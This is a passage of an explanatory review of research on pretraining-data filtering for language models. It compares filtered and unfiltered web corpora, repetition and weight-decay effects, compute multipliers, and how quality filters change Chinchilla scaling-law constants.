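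In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering by a single quality score makes a corpus too narrow. By their count, three topics account for 48 percent of FineWeb-Edu, while the top three in their own 2-trillion-token corpus account for 27 percent. They relaxed rules that tend to remove useful technical pages, such as a minimum share of alphabetic characters, which many pages of formulas don't meet. Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 48.1 when trained on 200 billion tokens of CuraWeb and 46.3 when trained on the same amount of DCLM-Baseline. The lead was about the same after 1 trillion tokens.

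Dataset builders ran all these comparisons themselves, and their own datasets usually came first. LAION, a nonprofit, provides an outside check in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*. It trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens, and ranked the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC first, DCLM-Baseline second and FineWeb-Edu third.

The 2024 methods are still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose developers rebuilt FineWeb-Edu with a different scoring model to avoid license restrictions. But developers now also repeat or rephrase the best text after selecting it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports training for several epochs on the top-rated parts of Nemotron-CC and leaving out the large middle-rated part. NVIDIA had previously rephrased only the top-rated text, but for *Nemotron 3 Nano*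 (2025) it also rephrased the next tier, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

### Data progress and model progress

If better filtering saves this much compute, it may explain a good part of the progress that people attribute to better algorithms. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made this argument from experience rather than measurements, and Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* also raised the possibility.

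A small experiment in 2026 measured progress in model recipes and progress in training corpora separately. The researchers took one open model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus at several compute budgets, adjusting the balance between parameters and tokens each time, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They used the scores to calculate compute multipliers, which show how many times more compute the older recipe or corpus needs to reach the same score.

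At 10^19 operations, the largest budget, the multiplier was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores across combinations of models and data.

The choice of benchmarks affects these figures considerably. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including research papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in English prose, so they measure little of what a model learns about code or law. The researchers expect coding or problem-solving benchmarks to produce very different multipliers.

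The experiment was also far from running out of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion. The optimal number of tokens grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a twelvefold reduction in compute corresponds to only about a 3.5-fold reduction in tokens.

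The researchers caution that data improvements may matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may be able to learn from a mixture of good and bad. Heavy filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to repeat it dozens of times, especially since developers now train leading models on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends. Most of the corpora in the experiment were selected from the same Common Crawl, and the researchers describe this kind of progress as using up a finite stock.

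## Scaling experiments in which the filtered text runs out

DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its pool. A rough calculation shows how good the kept text would have to be to make up for the discarded text. The calculation is only illustrative because it ignores duplicates and uses the 2023 repetition formula at repetition counts where that formula is too optimistic.

With a single pass over each dataset, a kept token must be worth about 63 pool tokens (240 divided by 3.8) for the kept text to match the full pool. A developer with enough compute for one pass over the pool could instead train on the kept text about 63 times. Under the formula, that repeated text is worth at most about 62 trillion effective tokens, so each kept token must still be worth about 4 pool tokens (240 divided by 62). With even more compute, the developer could repeat the pool as well, and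 the required value would rise back toward 63.

The twelvefold compute multiplier for corpora from 2019 to 2025 suggests how much better text can help. It is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as many tokens if the model and the dataset grow equally. For a dataset of 3.2 trillion tokens, that increase would lower the data term of the original Chinchilla law from about 0.129 to 0.091, or from 0.056 to 0.035 with the corrected constants.

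This conversion attributes only part of the gain to the text, since it also assumes a model 3.5 times larger for the older corpus. If a better token counts as q ordinary tokens, the same model needs 1/q of the tokens and therefore 1/q of the compute, so q is 12. One estimate is below the break-even value of 4 and the other is above it, but both are far below 63. The multiplier also came from small models that had more text than they needed, so it can't show whether strict filtering helps when text is limited.

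### Repeating the best text or loosening the filter

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline with one pass over ten times as much text from RefinedWeb, the less strictly filtered collection from which DCLM-Baseline keeps roughly the top tenth. Repeating DCLM-Baseline gave higher CORE scores at every compute budget they tested, up to a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

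The result of repeating filtered text depended on weight decay. At the usual setting, the largest model scored 55.0 after one epoch of filtered text and 48.9 after ten epochs of a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay raised the second score to 52.3. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs. Without such an adjustment, heavy repetition could make the filtered text worse than RefinedWeb.

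They also found that better datasets don't tolerate more repetition. A filtered dataset starts with an advantage, but loss on C4 showed similar diminishing returns whether the model was trained on repeated C4, RefinedWeb or DCLM-Baseline.

Ten epochs is a fairly easy test for the filter. By the 2023 formula, ten epochs of a tenth of the text give 78 percent as many effective tokens as one pass over all of it, so filtering helps if each selected token is worth more than about 1.3 ordinary ones. With compute for ten passes over the larger set, the selected tenth would be repeated for a hundred epochs, and each of its tokens would have to be worth about 4.8 ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues expect a similar reversal when text is much scarcer than compute. They think repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times would then probably beat repeating DCLM-Baseline many times.

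A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. In one test, the group built training sets of 138 billion tokens from a sample of DCLM-Baseline that contained many duplicates. Including up to five copies of the best documents, and progressively fewer of lower-ranked ones, produced a CORE score of 41.2. Using each document about three times scored 40.4, as did using only the best documents, five times each. The 0.8-point gap could easily be noise, but the graded method avoids an all-or-nothing threshold.

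Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, directly tested loosening the filter. They assumed unlimited ordinary web text but only a small stock of high-scoring pages. They trained models with about 100 million parameters on mixtures of the two, with the high-scoring pages supplying 10 to 100 percent of the training tokens, and measured loss on the documents used to train the quality classifier.

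The top 1 percent of pages contained 26 million tokens. For training runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the best results. In longer runs, the broader band between the 90th and 99th percentiles did better. At 30 billion tokens, training on the broader band gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 percent. When the researchers cut all the selections to about the same size, stricter selection always gave a lower loss, so the broader band did better in longer runs because it contained more text.

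The switch also came later when there was more good text. With stocks five times as large, it came at about 14 billion training tokens. With stocks ten times as large, the stricter band stayed ahead through 30 billion. Sedova and colleagues kept weight decay at one low value. Judging by the results of Fang and colleagues, a higher value would probably have delayed the switch further.

Mixing in fresh text makes repetition less harmful. In experiments with a small stock of German and unlimited English, the best number of passes over the German text rose to between 15 and 20. Ordinary text that a strict filter would remove can therefore be useful even to a developer who cares only about the scarce text.

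The argument that the filtering threshold should depend on compute first came from work on models trained on captioned images. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found that training on a filtered tenth of 128 million examples gave better results at first than training on the full set, but worse results after about 450 million training samples, when the model had seen each kept example about 35 times.

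### Training on the whole pool

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared datasets without a limit on compute, looking for the lowest loss each dataset could give at any model size and any length of training. This is the relevant comparison for a developer who has run out of text but still has compute available.

They didn't have the resources to do this with all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240-trillion-token DataComp-LM pool and filtered those. This kept each filtered set at the right size relative to its pool. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, adjusting weight decay and training length, and averaged the losses on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic text. The main experiment compared the smallest pool with five filtered versions of it.

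| Filter | Pages it removes | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with almost no common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Those with too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Those with a low score for being in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above, plus those that fail similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Also duplicates and those with low quality scores | 2.1% |

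With 15 million parameters, models trained on the full pool never matched the loss of those trained with the first four filters in the table, even after 100 billion training tokens. With 330 million parameters or more, the full pool gave a lower loss than all five filters once training had gone on long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the full pool. In these experiments, a large enough model did best with no data removed, whereas Sorscher and colleagues had recommended keeping the easy examples when data is scarce.

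The English filter would have removed more than 70 percent of the tokens in the winning dataset, even though the test text was in English. The filter presumably discards some usable English along with other languages and junk, and a model may also learn something about English from the rest.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, possibly too few for a fair test, so the researchers repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, about seven times what the filter would have left. Training on the full pool still gave better results.

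#### Adding junk

Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text a model can absorb by adding two kinds of junk to the smallest pool. The first was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words, and the second was additional web pages with their words shuffled.

Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the smallest model, but the harm shrank as models grew. With 330 million parameters, adding shuffled pages lowered the loss after about 11 billion training tokens, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool. That mixture was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens. Shuffled pages carry some information, because a page that contains both "France" and "Paris" suggests a connection between them whatever the word order. The random strings carry none, and larger models mostly learned to tolerate them.

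The one lasting harm from shuffling was that models trained on the shuffled pages lost their advantage in predicting a document's first word, because nothing at that point shows whether the text is in its normal order.

The researchers explain these results with a simple linear model that learns several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. If the model has enough capacity, it learns each task as well as if it were trained on that task alone, but a smaller model fails to learn some of them. This would explain why junk stops hurting large models, but not why low-quality pages help when text is scarce, because the proof assumes unlimited data.

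They expect false text to do more damage than meaningless text, because a model trained on many statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that claim. In a small check on four MMLU subjects, they used keywords to find related web pages and had GPT-5 mini classify them. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted the correct answer, but those that supported it outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

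#### Projecting to all of Common Crawl

The training needed to reach the crossing point grows faster than the pool. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the full pool beat the best RefinedWeb result after about one epoch with 670 million tokens, three epochs with 2 billion and ten epochs with 10 billion. A fifteenfold larger pool therefore needed roughly 150 times as many training tokens. An 80-million-parameter model reached the crossing point with the smallest pool but not with the largest, so a larger pool requires a larger model as well as longer training to reach it.

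Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take for the unfiltered 240-trillion-token pool to overtake RefinedWeb. They fitted a power law relating pool size to the compute needed, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four epochs. Both fits give about 10^30 operations. The researchers put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10^26 operations, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

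The agreement between the two versions is less reassuring than it looks, because they describe very different training runs. At 10^30 operations, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for some 40 epochs of the pool, while four epochs implies one with about 170 trillion parameters. The largest pool in the experiments was also 24,000 times smaller than the one in the projection. The direction of the trend seems much better supported than the number.

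The researchers list several other limits. They used only dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token, and they didn't vary the order or weighting of the data or test the effects of later training stages. Synthetic text might delay the crossing by adding to the filtered text. Their samples also contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl. This could matter a lot, because Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates rose from 33 to 83 percent of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from 20 times as many crawl files. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to be important as long as compute is the bottleneck.

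#### Why ten epochs of filtered text can also win

The success of repeated DCLM-Baseline text in the 2025 experiments doesn't contradict this. Fang and colleagues stopped at the compute needed for one pass over the larger dataset, while Mohri and colleagues trained on each dataset until further training brought little improvement. By the 2023 formula, the break-even value is 1.3 in the first case and close to 10 in the second, so a filter whose tokens have a value of 3 would beat the larger dataset in the first case but not in the second.

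The studies also use different measures. CORE is a benchmark score, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that classifier filters can raise benchmark scores while raising loss on good text. A filter might therefore keep its advantage longer on benchmarks than on loss. However, Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same trends on three easy benchmarks, though those results were much noisier.

### How filters change the constants

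In all these break-even values, quality acts as a multiplier on tokens. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether quality also changes the rest of the scaling law. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering or removing duplicates and 9 by having a language model rewrite pages. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each dataset and type of test text. Every run lasted one epoch, so repetition does not affect the results.

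The filters shifted all five constants, often in opposing directions. Filtered datasets with a better (higher) data exponent also tended to have a worse (higher) coefficient on the data term, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Some of this correlation would appear without any real effect, because over a limited range of dataset sizes, a high exponent with a high coefficient gives nearly the same curve as a low exponent with a low one.

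The exponents determine how a developer should divide extra compute between parameters and text. According to the fit, when compute grows tenfold, the number of tokens should grow by a factor of about 3.3 for the starting dataset and about 5 after offensive pages are removed. If that is right, filtering can make a shortage worse both by shrinking the supply of text and by making the optimal amount grow faster with compute. At the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the optimal number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

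The fitted curves also cross, so the dataset with the lowest loss at a small scale is often not the best at a larger one. Li, Fang and colleagues had found in DataComp-LM that datasets kept much the same ranking across scales. But they used benchmark scores, compared models they had trained, and enlarged the pool along with the training budget. Ardalani and colleagues used loss and extrapolated their curves far beyond their data. Their filtered-text runs used at most 40 billion tokens, compared with 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, which used roughly 20,000 times the compute of their largest possible run. Both groups found that selecting pages by how many others link to them is no better than using all the text.

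There are good reasons to distrust the extended curves. The fit for one deduplicated dataset has a loss floor of only 0.05, which would mean that a perfect model could predict almost every word of human writing. With that fit's constants, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have a plausible total loss of about 1.7, but about 1.4 of it would come from the data term, the part due to limited text. The corrected Chinchilla law gives about 0.03 for the same number of tokens. Different test text and ways of counting tokens can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The fit's data term includes most of the loss that comes from the ordinary unpredictability of language, so additional text looks far more valuable than it is.

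Ardalani and colleagues examined this problem in an appendix, where the standard formula gave a floor below 0.1 for 59 percent of 299 combinations of training and test text. This failure was more common when the training and test text differed and when there were few large runs to fit. Adding a penalty that pulls the floor toward a theoretical estimate cut that share to 3.3 percent, and the constants still differed consistently between filters.

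That supports the claim that filtering changes more than the value of a token. It gives much less support to the specific crossings or the ratio of 182, which come from the original fits. The same is true of their estimate that removing exact duplicates, about 17 percent of the text, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100.
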